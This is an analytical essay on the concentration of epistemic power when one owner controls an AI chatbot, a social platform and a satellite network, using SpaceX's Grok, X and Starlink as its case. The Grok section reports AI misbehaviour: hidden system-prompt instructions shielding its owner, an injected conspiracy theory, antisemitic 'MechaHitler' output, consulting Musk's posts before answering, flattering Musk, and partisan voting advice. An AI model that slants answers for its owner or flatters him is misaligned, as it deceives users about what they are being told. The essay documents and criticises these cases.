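# Owning an AI model, a social platform and a satellite network: the risk to public knowledge and the remedies

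## What epistemic power means, and how models, platforms and networks confer it

Epistemic power is the ability to influence what other people believe, know or can find out. Teachers have it over pupils, newspapers have it over readers, and governments have a great deal of it over citizens who have no other source of news. People have worried about its concentration since at least the time of the American newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst, and they now worry about companies that run AI chatbots, social media platforms and internet networks. Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* reported that in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired the AI firm xAI, which put the chatbot Grok, the social platform X and the satellite internet service Starlink under one owner. It is an open question whether one owner has more power over what people believe than three separate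 owners would.

### Epistemic power and narrative control

Archer, Cawston and colleagues write in *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power* that people have epistemic power to the extent that they can influence what others think, believe and know, and to the extent that they can enable or disable someone else's influence. For example, a politician who convinces an audience that a newspaper prints fake news has weakened the newspaper's influence without disputing any of its stories.

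The same philosophers treat credibility and attention as separate sources of epistemic power. Their example is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who threatened to keep bombing until a major newspaper published his manifesto against technology. Publication probably made few people trust him more, but it brought his ideas to readers disposed to like them. So a platform owner who decides what users see can have a lot of epistemic power even if most users distrust the owner.

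An owner can have epistemic power without using it. In *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Keith Harris describes a relation in which one party can control the evidence available to another, who cannot do the same in return. Parents stand in this relation to small children, usually to the children's benefit. For Harris the capacity is enough, so an owner who has not interfered so far may still have the power to do so later. Harris adds that heavy-handed control is easy to notice and leads people who notice it to look for other sources, which is why some governments prefer to make unwelcome evidence tedious to reach instead of banning it.

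Narrative control is the use of epistemic power to make one account of events prevail and rival accounts hard to find or believe. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws a related distinction between power over what counts as fact and power over how people interpret the facts. Two broadcasters can report the same unemployment figure, one as a recovery and the other as a failure. Neither has narrative control as long as viewers can easily find the other's account.

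### Why market power is a different thing

A firm has market power when it can raise prices without losing much business to competitors. A chatbot company that gives its product away and faces half a dozen rivals might have no market power, yet it could still choose what millions of people read about an election.

Competition law mostly addresses market power and can miss epistemic power. In *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the economist Andrea Prat gives the example of a merger between a newspaper and a television news channel. Hardly anyone cancels a newspaper because a channel has become cheaper, so the two barely compete on price, and the merger is "typically a nonevent" for a competition authority. But the public loses an independent source of news, which weakens media plurality, the condition in which no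 owner supplies too much of what the public reads, sees and hears.

Prat proposes measuring attention share, the fraction of a person's news consumption that comes from one owner's outlets, averaged over all voters. He imagines a country of 20 million people with two television channels, each watched by 10 million. The first channel's viewers get no other news, while the second channel's viewers also read newspapers or websites. The channels have equal ratings, but the first has an attention share of 50% and the second only 18.75%. Prat assumes for simplicity that some voters are naive and that each naive voter follows one of their news sources at random. The largest share of the vote an outlet can swing is then its attention share multiplied by the fraction of voters who are naive. If one voter in five were naive, the first channel could swing at most 10% of the vote, though its actual influence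 could be smaller. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) likewise derives an upper bound on a media organisation's ability to make voters choose differently than they would under unbiased reporting.

The two standards led to different conclusions when Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky in 2017. The European Commission found no competition problem. Britain's competition authority, which assessed plurality, put the combined attention share of Sky and Murdoch's British newspapers at about 10% and concluded that the deal might harm the public interest unless Fox sold off Sky News. Fox never completed the purchase.

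### What each layer can do

Models, platforms and networks are three layers, meaning stages at which an owner can shape information on its way to a person.

A model determines which facts its users see and how those facts are framed. Someone who asks a chatbot about a war gets a single answer, with no sign of what was left out. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models now curate the information people receive, often in place of a search engine. It cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of roughly 9% of newly published US news articles, so a model's selection and framing also reach people who never use a chatbot. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), when everyone relies on a few models to select information, authority over which knowledge spreads becomes concentrated in a few institutions, many of them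 private. The paper links this to agenda-setting, an old finding from media research that what people can readily see affects what they think is politically important.

A platform chooses who sees what. Its ranking system can bury a post without deleting it, and the author may never know. Responsibility is hard to assign because, as Prat notes, the stories in a Facebook feed depend partly on the user, partly on the user's connections and partly on a secret algorithm.

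A network's operator controls who is connected but does not write or rank content. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the operator can block or slow a service far more easily than change the words on a page, so its power is mostly the power to withhold access. That can matter more than persuasion when there is no substitute. A person who doubts one chatbot can quickly ask another, but a military unit with a single satellite link has no alternative if that link is cut. After restrictions on Starlink and its military counterpart Starshield slowed Ukrainian drones, Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) could not establish who had ordered the restrictions or on whose authority.

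### What joint ownership could add

All of this would be true of three unconnected companies. For joint ownership to be worse, something has to happen between the layers, and there are four plausible candidates:

- False confirmation: several channels repeat one claim and seem to confirm it independently.
- Data foreclosure: the owner keeps one layer's data from the rivals of another layer.
- Cross-layer leverage: the owner uses control of one layer to gain or protect something in another.
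- A lost check: a platform no longer has a reason to expose the bias of its sister model, or the reverse.

If none of the four occurs in a given case, the owner simply has three separate kinds of power.

**False confirmation.** A hypothetical example shows how much agreement between independent sources can raise a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and then a source that is right 70% of the time asserts it. The reader's odds go from even to 7 to 3, or 70%. A second independent source with the same accuracy raises the odds to 49 to 9, or about 84%, and a third raises them to 343 to 27, or about 93%.

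| Sources that agree | Correct belief if they are independent | Correct belief if one owner wrote them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | about 84% | 70% |
| 3 | about 93% | 70% |

Real channels are often only partly independent, so they fall between the columns. If there is an even chance that the second source merely copies the first, two agreeing sources justify a belief of about 75%. For a single owner, 70% may be too high. If the owner would have published the claim whether or not it was true, all three assertions together provide no evidence, and the reader should stay at 50%.

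Careful readers could make these corrections if they knew who was behind each source, but the evidence suggests that many would not. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement was false as when it came from independent primary sources. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, also found that many people count overlapping information twice, though this varied substantially between people and depended heavily on the complexity of the problem. These studies tested reasoning in general, not the use of a chatbot and a feed with a common owner. Such overlap does occur, however. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) described Grok checking Musk's feed before answering controversial questions. A user who read Musk's post on X and then asked Grok about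 it could have mistaken one opinion for two. Marchal and colleagues foresee this problem on a larger scale, with AI agents producing material that appears to come from many unrelated sources.

**Data foreclosure.** Foreclosure means denying or degrading a rival's access to an input or a route to customers. Posts on a large platform are a useful input for training a model and for answering questions about today's news. An owner of both can give its own model full access and shut other developers out. Marchal and colleagues warn that if proprietary data streams come to drive the abilities of the best models, whoever holds the streams could gain outsized influence over public discussion. But a developer shut out of a platform is in trouble only if no other source records the same events as quickly. The Commission considered a similar risk when it examined whether a merged Fox and Sky could withhold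 Fox's films from competing broadcasters or keep competing channels off Sky's service. It decided that the danger was small, partly because competitors could buy comparable programmes elsewhere.

**Cross-layer leverage** is the use of one layer to gain an advantage in another. Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a car manufacturer who also owns a newspaper. Cars bring in far more money than news, so the owner is tempted to offer the government favorable coverage in return for a tariff on imported cars. A satellite network raises the stakes, because a government may depend on it. Officials who need the network have a reason to go easy on the same owner's platform, even if the owner never threatens them. Leverage is therefore hard to prove, since an investigator may find no order or message.

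*Media Mergers and Media Bias with Rational Consumers* (Anderson and McLaren, 2010) gives the best account of how a single owner can hide facts that rival publishers would reveal. In its economic model, news organisations can leave out facts but cannot invent them. When two publishers with opposed politics investigate the same matter, any proof that either finds helps one side, and the publisher on that side prints it. If only one publisher remains, it prints only the proof that helps its side. Readers know that the publisher is biased, but they cannot tell whether it withheld a story or found nothing.

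Suppose, again only for illustration, that the remaining publisher finds proof half the time and that the truth is equally likely to help or hurt its side. It will print nothing in three cases out of four, because half the time it finds no proof and another quarter of the time it finds something damaging. A reader who understands all this and sees no story should put the chance of a damaging truth at two in three. If a rival had been in business to publish the damaging proof, the reader would have been certain. Suppression therefore leaves even a perfectly rational public less sure of the damaging truth.

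The model applies imperfectly to AI. A platform's owner has a commercial reason to publicize slanted answers from a popular chatbot that someone else owns, and a chatbot's owner has no reason to conceal how someone else's platform ranks posts. Common ownership weakens the incentive to disclose in both cases. Outsiders can still find such problems. Techdirt credited Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, with the discovery about Grok and Musk's feed, and competing laboratories still have a strong incentive to look. The loss of scrutiny is most serious where outsiders cannot test the system, as with a ranking algorithm that only the platform can inspect.

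Paying the media to suppress a story also costs less when there are fewer owners. In Prat's model, a politician must compensate each outlet for the scoop it gives up, so the total cost rises with the number of independent owners. He reports that a country's top elected official stays in office for about five years on average where the five largest newspapers have less than 75% of the audience, and more than ten years where they have more. This is a correlation, and long-lived governments may themselves encourage media concentration.

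### The case for a new owner

A serious counterargument, based largely on Anderson and McLaren's model, is that a purchase by an owner with different politics can add to the diversity of views, even if it leaves fewer owners. In that model, the facts come out because owners have opposing politics. If every existing outlet leans the same way, they may all pass over the same stories, and a buyer who leans the other way will run them.

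The point about the buyer's arrival is fair, but it does less to justify the buyer's second and third purchases. One dissenting outlet is enough to publish a verifiable fact, and every further acquisition removes somebody who might have published facts damaging to the buyer. A defender can answer that a published fact may not reach many people. The model assumes that everyone reads both newspapers, which Anderson and McLaren themselves call unrealistic, and a dissenter with a large platform reaches people whom a small one would miss. The strength of that answer depends on who the audience is and what else they read. More voices also do not guarantee a better-informed public. Harris points out on the Blog of the APA that people caught between rival controllers of evidence may end up disoriented, with no idea whom to trust.

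### Three legal remedies

Common carriage is a legal duty to serve all customers and carry all messages on equal terms. Under this duty, the owner of a satellite network and a social platform could keep both businesses but could not slow a rival platform's traffic to help its own.

Structural separation is a rule that bars the owner of one line of business from owning or operating another. It could require a company to sell either its AI model or its social platform.

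An interoperability mandate legally requires a service to let rival services connect and exchange data with it. People could then leave a platform for a competitor and still exchange posts with friends who stayed.

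## SpaceX: one company with Grok, X and Starlink

Elon Musk controlled Grok, X and Starlink for more than two years before mergers in 2025 and 2026 brought them into a single company. SpaceX opened Starlink to customers in 2020. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In March 2023 he founded xAI, which released Grok that November and built it into the X app.

### How the holdings came together

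xAI bought X in March 2025 and paid entirely in its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, again for shares, at a valuation of $250 billion. SpaceX then sold shares to the public for the first time in June and raised $75 billion, the largest such offering ever according to Urwin (2026), in *Everything You Need to Know About the SpaceX IPO*.

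In August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, which makes software that helps programmers write code, for $60 billion in shares. The purchase adds little directly to Musk's epistemic power, because few people get their news from a coding tool. SpaceX wanted Cursor partly for its record of programmers' requests and corrections, which it expects will improve Grok. In October SpaceX renamed its AI unit SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The unit now holds Grok, X, Cursor and SpaceX's data centres.

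The clearest effect of the mergers was financial. In 2025 the connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the businesses that now form the AI unit lost $6.4 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the proceeds of its share offering to a purchase of radio spectrum and to debts connected with X, xAI and the investment firm Valor. If X were a separate company and its owner's politics drove advertisers away, it would have to win them back or shrink. As part of SpaceX, it can rely on satellite revenue instead. This is a mild form of cross-layer leverage that works without anyone giving a secret order.

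The subsidy may already be shrinking. SpaceX had operating income of $2.79 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $2.37 billion from connectivity (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Rockets and AI together earned the remaining $0.4 billion or so, whereas AI had made large losses a year earlier. But SpaceX also spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the quarter, and it needs its other businesses and its lenders to pay for them.

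### Who controls SpaceX

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. The public holds Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Musk holds nearly all of the Class B shares, which carry ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the largest share offering in history, put Musk's voting power at 85.1% before the sale and 84.4% after it. Both figures count shares that Musk had the option to buy. Without those shares, his voting power after the sale was 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the offering used their right to buy extra shares.

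His share of the company itself is much smaller, at about 46%, including some shares that he can vote but has yet to earn. For every dollar of value that a slanted feed or chatbot costs SpaceX, other shareholders lose about 54 cents.

Class B shareholders also elect 51% of the board, rounded up, or five of its eight directors. Only they can remove Musk as chairman and chief executive. When Musk sells a Class B share, it normally becomes a Class A share, and other people own only about 477 million Class B shares. He could therefore sell most of his stake and still choose a majority of the board, as long as he kept slightly more Class B shares than all the other holders combined. On the prospectus's figures, those shares would be less than 4% of the company.

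SpaceX is also a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for one in which a single person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a company may do without

- a board with a majority of independent directors
- fully independent committees for pay and for choosing directors
- yearly reviews of how those committees perform.

SpaceX must still have an independent audit committee. The exemptions made less difference at first than they might have, because its board judged five of its eight members to be independent. But directors count as independent if they have no disqualifying ties to the company, and Musk has enough votes to dismiss any of the five.

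Ordinary shareholders would find it hard to object, either in court or through a shareholder vote. Under SpaceX's bylaws, only investors with at least 3% of the shares can sue directors on the company's behalf, and at the offering price 3% was worth about $53 billion. To put a proposal to a vote, such as one for an outside audit of X's ranking system, an investor must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and canvass holders of two-thirds of the votes.

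SpaceX also warned in the prospectus that it depends heavily on Musk, who runs Tesla too, and that he may compete with it or take opportunities elsewhere. It warned that Grok's less restrained modes could produce misinformation or abusive images, and that regulators were already investigating sexualised images made with its AI. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry in February 2026 into Grok's use of Europeans' personal data on X. SpaceX added that foreign governments might retaliate for the use of its satellites in war zones. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so the prospectus presents harm to the public as a financial risk to the company, such as a fine or a lost market.

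SpaceX warned investors that its relations with federal agencies may depend on which party holds the presidency or Congress. The company earns significant revenue from those agencies and needs their licences to launch rockets and use spectrum. It is in the same position as Prat's car manufacturer, who owns a newspaper and wants a tariff. Its dependence on government gives SpaceX a motive to please whoever is in power, but is not evidence that the company has used X or Grok to do so.

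### Why merger review had little to examine

In the United States, the parties to a large merger must normally notify the antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. A deal is exempt if the same person already controls both sides, which for a corporation generally means holding at least half of the votes. European merger law applies to lasting changes of control, and a transfer between two companies with the same controller does not usually count as a change of control. The reasoning is that two firms under one controller were not really competing, so their merger does not remove a competitor.

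SpaceX's accounts describe xAI, X and SpaceX as "entities under common control", which is why the company restated its past results as if the businesses had always been together. This is an accounting description, and merger authorities apply different tests. Whether the American exemption from merger notification covered the 2025 and 2026 deals depends on the votes Musk held in each company at the time. An exempt merger can still be unlawful. The agencies can still investigate, but they would have to show harm to competition from joining businesses that one person already ran.

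The last clear change of control was the purchase of Twitter in 2022. The American waiting period for that deal ended in June 2022, nine months before xAI existed, so nobody could have assessed Twitter's combination with Grok then. Musk did not need permission to start an AI company afterwards, because merger review covers purchases and he built the model himself. Even a full review in 2026 would probably have focused on prices and competitors, and the Fox and Sky case showed that this approach can miss a loss of media plurality altogether.

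A fair objection is that if Musk already controlled everything, blocking the merger would have left his epistemic power about where it was. I think that is mostly right about what people read on X or hear from Grok, but less so about money and accountability. Separate companies with separate investors have to justify favours to each other, while a single company can decide these things internally. Without the merger, xAI's investors could have asked why X gave its data to a sister company for a low price, and SpaceX's could have refused to cover X's debts.

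### Links between the layers

Documents show several connections between the model, the platform and the network, the strongest being between Grok and X. SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI and says Grok has proprietary access to a live stream of about 350 million posts a day. Grok is trained on public posts and uses them to answer questions about current events.

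Rivals do not get the same terms. Since June 2025, X's developer agreement has barred customers from using posts to train or fine-tune a frontier model, though they can still pay for a live stream of posts for other purposes. This is data foreclosure in the sense used in the previous section, but its effect is uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build frontier models without this permission, so X's posts are not essential for a capable model. But the posts are harder to replace in the first minutes after an earthquake or a shooting, when witnesses may have posted on X before reporters arrive.

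Grok also influences X. The X app displays a prominent Grok button, and SpaceX says that Grok improves the platform's recommendations as well as answering questions. A change to the model could therefore affect both the answer a user receives and the posts they see next. The posts could plausibly then seem to confirm the answer when the same model shaped both, particularly since Grok has at times consulted Musk's own posts. Researchers would need to test the feed and the chatbot together to show that this matters in practice.

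Starlink's ties to the other two are looser:

- **Data.** Starlink revised its privacy policy in January 2026 to let the company train AI models on customers' data unless they opt out. Encryption hides most of what customers read, so account, device and connection records are likely to be the bulk of what Starlink can offer.
- **Executives.** Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at Starlink, became president of xAI in April 2026. Musk is chief executive of the whole company, and one board oversees it.
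- **Customers.** SpaceX told investors that its existing government relationships give it an advantage in selling AI to governments. An agency that already buys launches or satellite links may find it convenient to buy Grok as well.

Other links are so far only feared. Starlink could slow a rival platform or chatbot, or carry X and Grok free of charge. X could bury posts that criticise Starlink. SpaceX could threaten a government with the loss of satellite service unless it treated X more leniently, although in Brazil in 2024 it was a court that put pressure on the company, when it targeted Starlink's money in a dispute about X. SpaceX also plans to put AI data centres in orbit from 2028 and connect them to users through Starlink, which would tie the model to the network much more closely. For now, the documents show that the model and the platform are closely joined, while the network mainly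 contributes money, staff and customers.

### How many people the company reaches

SpaceX reported about 550 million monthly users of X and Grok combined in March 2026, of whom 117 million used Grok's AI features. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier draft of the prospectus, defines a monthly user as anyone with an account who opened either service at least once in 30 days. It also reports 1.3 billion accounts active over a year, but that total may include bots and spam.

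Starlink is far smaller, with 10.3 million subscribers in March and 12 million at the end of June, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Gerut's figure of 1.6 million more in the third quarter brings the total to about 13.6 million. Each subscriber is a service line, which may serve a whole household, and the count excludes airlines, shipping companies and others with negotiated contracts. Starlink now has something like 1% of the world's fixed broadband lines. Musk told analysts that it was "not out of the question" that Starlink would one day carry most of the world's internet (Fortune, 2026).

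Very few people depend on SpaceX for their AI model, social platform and internet connection all at once. Most X users connect through another company's network. Subscriber counts also give little information about the places where Starlink has no substitute.

The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 12% of American adults regularly got news on X, and that 9% got news from AI chatbots often or sometimes. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for the same year asked about the previous week and found that 23% of Americans used X for news. Across the 48 countries and territories it surveyed, 7% of people used chatbots for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25. In October 2026, Pew found that 8% of Americans use chatbots for election information.

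The chatbot figures cover every company's products, so the share who rely on Grok must be smaller. They also don't measure indirect influence, such as when a journalist finds a story on X and passes it on to readers who have never opened the app.

### Prat's index, worked for users of X and Grok

Prat's attention share can give a rough estimate of an owner's power from these habits. In its simplest version, if a person follows *n* sources and one owner has *g* of them, that owner's share of the person's attention is *g/n*. The average of this share over all voters is *α*.

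Prat's *Media Power* then asks how large a lead a biased owner could overturn. Suppose that a fraction *s* of honest reports favour the better candidate, and that every voter is naive, follows one report at random and votes accordingly. With honest reporting everywhere, the better candidate gets a share *s* of the vote and wins by *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. Now suppose that one owner's outlets always favour the other candidate. The better candidate gets only (1 − *α*)*s* and loses if this is below one half. The largest lead that the owner can overturn is therefore

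*power = α / (1 − α)*

when *α* is below one half. At one half or above, the owner can overturn any lead, and the index is 100%.

The table compares a light user who follows ten sources with a heavy user who follows four. Both follow X and Grok. For each, the table shows the user's attention share and the index for an imaginary electorate made up entirely of such users.

| | X alone | Grok alone | X and Grok under one owner |
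|---|---|---|---|
| Light user: attention share | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Electorate of light users: power | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| Heavy user: attention share | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Electorate of heavy users: power | 33% | 33% | 100% |

The index is higher for a joint owner than for two separate owners combined, and the gap grows as people depend more on the two services. Among heavy users, each separate owner could overturn a 33-point lead, while a joint owner could overturn any lead.

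A real electorate contains many people who use neither X nor Grok. Suppose that 5% of voters are heavy users, 15% are light users and 80% follow other sources. The joint owner's attention share is then 5.5%, and its power is 5.8%, enough in the worst case to reverse a result of 52.9% to 47.1%. Separate owners of X and Grok would each have a power of 2.8%, so at these levels of use joint ownership adds almost nothing to their combined power. It does ensure that both services favour the same candidate, whereas separate owners might favour different candidates and cancel each other out.

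These numbers are upper bounds and rest on strong assumptions, since most voters are not naive and most posts on X come from people Musk does not direct. The index also gives Starlink a score of zero, because a satellite network does not publish news, and leaves out false confirmation, because each imaginary voter hears only one report. Even a small index is not reassuring by itself, because a few points could decide a close election.

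### What limits Musk's power

Public shareholders are a weak check on what X and Grok show people. They cannot outvote Musk, and few could afford to sue. They can sell their shares, and by August 2026 the price had fallen by about half from its peak. A falling price costs Musk money, and Gerut reported that he cannot sell his own shares until 2027, but it does not remove him as controlling shareholder. Disclosure is a more useful result of SpaceX becoming a public company. It has to publish its finances and main risks, and much of what outsiders know about the ties between Grok and X comes from its filings.

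Rival AI companies are a stronger check, since they can give people different answers from Grok's. SpaceX now earns a great deal by renting computing power to several of them. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 processors, and it keeps the rights to its models and data. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to about half of the AI unit's third-quarter revenue. Google also leases capacity from SpaceX.

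The arrangement also gives SpaceX some power over its tenants. After the first three months, either side can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX told investors that it could take capacity back for its own projects. A tenant that lost so many processors might have trouble replacing them quickly. But SpaceX would lose billions of dollars in rent by ending the agreements, and Anthropic's customers could move to another of Grok's rivals rather than to Grok.

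Users can also leave X. Many opened accounts on Bluesky, a competing platform, after the American election of November 2024, and *The Guardian* stopped posting on X that month. SpaceX's combined total still grew from 520 million monthly users in December 2025 to 550 million in March 2026. The number of people using Grok's features rose by nearly as much, from 89 million to 117 million, while the number who used X without them rose only from 431 million to 433 million.

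When people leave X, Musk can reach fewer users, but X can also become less varied for those who stay. If the people who leave are mostly his critics, the remaining users lose the replies and corrections those critics would have posted.

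## Grok: how an owner can steer a model's answers

Steering means deliberately changing a model's answers through its instructions, sources or training. Grok is the best-documented example because Musk complains about its answers in public and users have repeatedly found xAI's instructions to it. xAI has deliberately changed the political slant of Grok's answers. But some of Grok's most notorious failures look like side effects, at least one has no good explanation, and its answers have continued to contradict Musk on subjects he cares about.

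### Four ways to steer a model

The quickest method is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the operator gives a model before the user's message. An operator can add a sentence in minutes, and it applies to every conversation. Editing the prompt is also the easiest method to detect, since users can often get a model to repeat its instructions. xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025, though readers have to trust that the published text is the complete prompt in use.

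The answers of a chatbot that searches the web also depend on which pages the search returns. The operator can block a site or rank it lower, and the change takes effect at once. Users can see which pages an answer cites but not which ones the search left out. If the operator also owns a social platform, a change in how that platform finds and ranks posts could alter the chatbot's answers without any change to the model.

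Training takes weeks or months and leaves nothing that an outsider can read. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, explains that companies choose the text a model learns from, then hire workers to score its answers, which trains it to give more of the kind of answers that score well. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI had told its raters to look out for "woke ideology". In June 2025, Musk proposed that Grok rewrite the whole body of human knowledge and then be retrained on the result.

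A model can also pick up a slant during training that nobody intended. Musk admitted in 2026 that xAI had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's GPT models, meaning that it trained Grok on their answers. Grok may have picked up some of their political slant that way.

Finally, a company can filter answers after the model has written them. It can install a filter in hours. Users notice when a chatbot refuses to answer, but they usually can't tell whether a filter, an instruction or training is responsible. They may never notice a filter that replaces an answer with a blander one.

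### What went wrong with Grok in 2025

In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, users got it to display its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok had been naming Musk when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X. xAI removed the instruction. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone.

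Nobody writes a line like that by accident, so the steering was deliberate. Only the company's word supports the claim that the employee acted alone. Even if that claim is true, one person could protect the owner's reputation in every conversation, and it took outsiders to notice.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that somebody is organising the killing of white people. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often posted about attacks on white farmers there. xAI said that early that morning someone had changed the instructions for Grok's reply bot on X without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor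 Grok around the clock. It never said who had made the change or why.

People noticed the instruction because it was so crude. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted for months. The known incidents are therefore probably a skewed sample, since clumsy steering is easier for outsiders to catch.

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Within days, xAI had added a line to Grok's published system prompt instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and removed the line.

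In its apology four days later, the company blamed an update to software around the model. It said the update had revived old instructions for about 16 hours, telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, and that Grok had then imitated extremist users. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. xAI clearly wanted Grok to be less cautious, but nobody has produced evidence that it wanted Grok to express Nazi views. The company's explanation implies that strangers can influence Grok's answers through what they post on X.

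**Looking up Musk's views.** xAI released Grok 4 in July, the day after the Hitler posts. The researcher Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. He found no instruction telling it to do this. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because it could identify xAI as its maker, had searched for the views of the company or Musk. xAI then instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis.

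This account fits what Willison saw. If it is right, Musk influenced Grok's answers without giving an order, just by posting often on a platform that Grok searches.

An exchange in the same week of July attracted far less attention but is better evidence of intent. A user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, a favourite theme of his. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its system prompt. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. So an owner who controls the instructions may still not get quite the politics he wants.

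In November, around the time xAI released Grok 4.1, Grok began to praise Musk absurdly. It ranked him as the world's top human and judged him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, which means wording questions to trick a model. That explains some of the replies at most, because many people had simply asked Grok to compare Musk with somebody else. Reviewers found the new version more eager to please in general, but that should make it flatter the user rather than Musk. Grok also learns from X, where Musk has many admirers, which may have contributed. No instruction to flatter him has come to light, and the episode remains unexplained.

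### Grokipedia

Musk stated Grokipedia's political aim in advance. He launched the online encyclopedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which he considers "woke", after delaying it to purge what he called propaganda. It opened with more than 800,000 articles and had over 5.6 million by early 2026. Some are near copies of Wikipedia articles. Musk said the duplication was intentional because his team had told Grok to start from Wikipedia's top million articles and change them.

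Readers of Grokipedia can only suggest changes, and Grok decides which to accept, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers can edit articles directly and argue over each other's changes. Grok also came to make most of the suggestions. An analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center found that AI-written proposals overtook human ones in December 2025 and made up more than three-quarters of the total. From late April to September 2026 the site barely changed because Grok had stopped editing it and reviewing suggestions.

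Journalists found Grokipedia pages that gave credence to conspiracy theories, including one that treated white genocide in South Africa as real and ongoing. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found citations to sources that did not exist. A Cornell preprint counted 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, though these were a tiny share of the total. Some of this is probably steering, and some is ordinary error with no political benefit, such as confusing PolitiFact's founder with a baseball coach of the same name.

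Grokipedia can influence people who don't read it, because other companies' chatbots use it as a source. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often cited it, and The Verge found it among the sources for AI products from Google and Microsoft. Someone who doubts Grok and asks a competitor could therefore get Grok's version again and mistake it for independent confirmation, even if the two chatbots have different owners. But Grokipedia's reach also depends on companies that Musk does not control. Its visibility in Google's search results dropped sharply in February 2026, and it reappeared and faded again later in the year.

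### Two tests of political slant

In October 2026 a research group called Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 mostly chose Republicans and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol almost always chose Democrats.

The main sample covered 479 races for Congress and state governorships. Convovo named only the race, asked for one candidate and told the model not to hedge. It asked each question three times, with web search on, through the companies' developer interfaces (APIs), which programmers use to send questions from their own software. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) contains the following totals, calculated from Convovo's published data, or the figures needed to calculate them.

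| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Neither party's candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The widely reported figures of 92% Republican for Grok and 97% Democratic for GPT are shares of only the answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties. Across all answers, Grok named a Republican 66% of the time and GPT named a Democrat 75% of the time.

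The two models also used different sources. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Grok referred to X in 41% of its answers, to a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% and to the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also used non-partisan databases such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. It looked up health care and abortion more often, while Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes and crime. GPT sometimes researched only the Democrat. Grok more often compared both candidates, and was more likely to pick the Democrat if the Republican was involved in a serious controversy.

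IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) noted that GPT's favoured sources included outlets with OpenAI content partnerships. Grok's heavy use of X looks like an effect of common ownership, but a contract can evidently also lead a model to favour a source.

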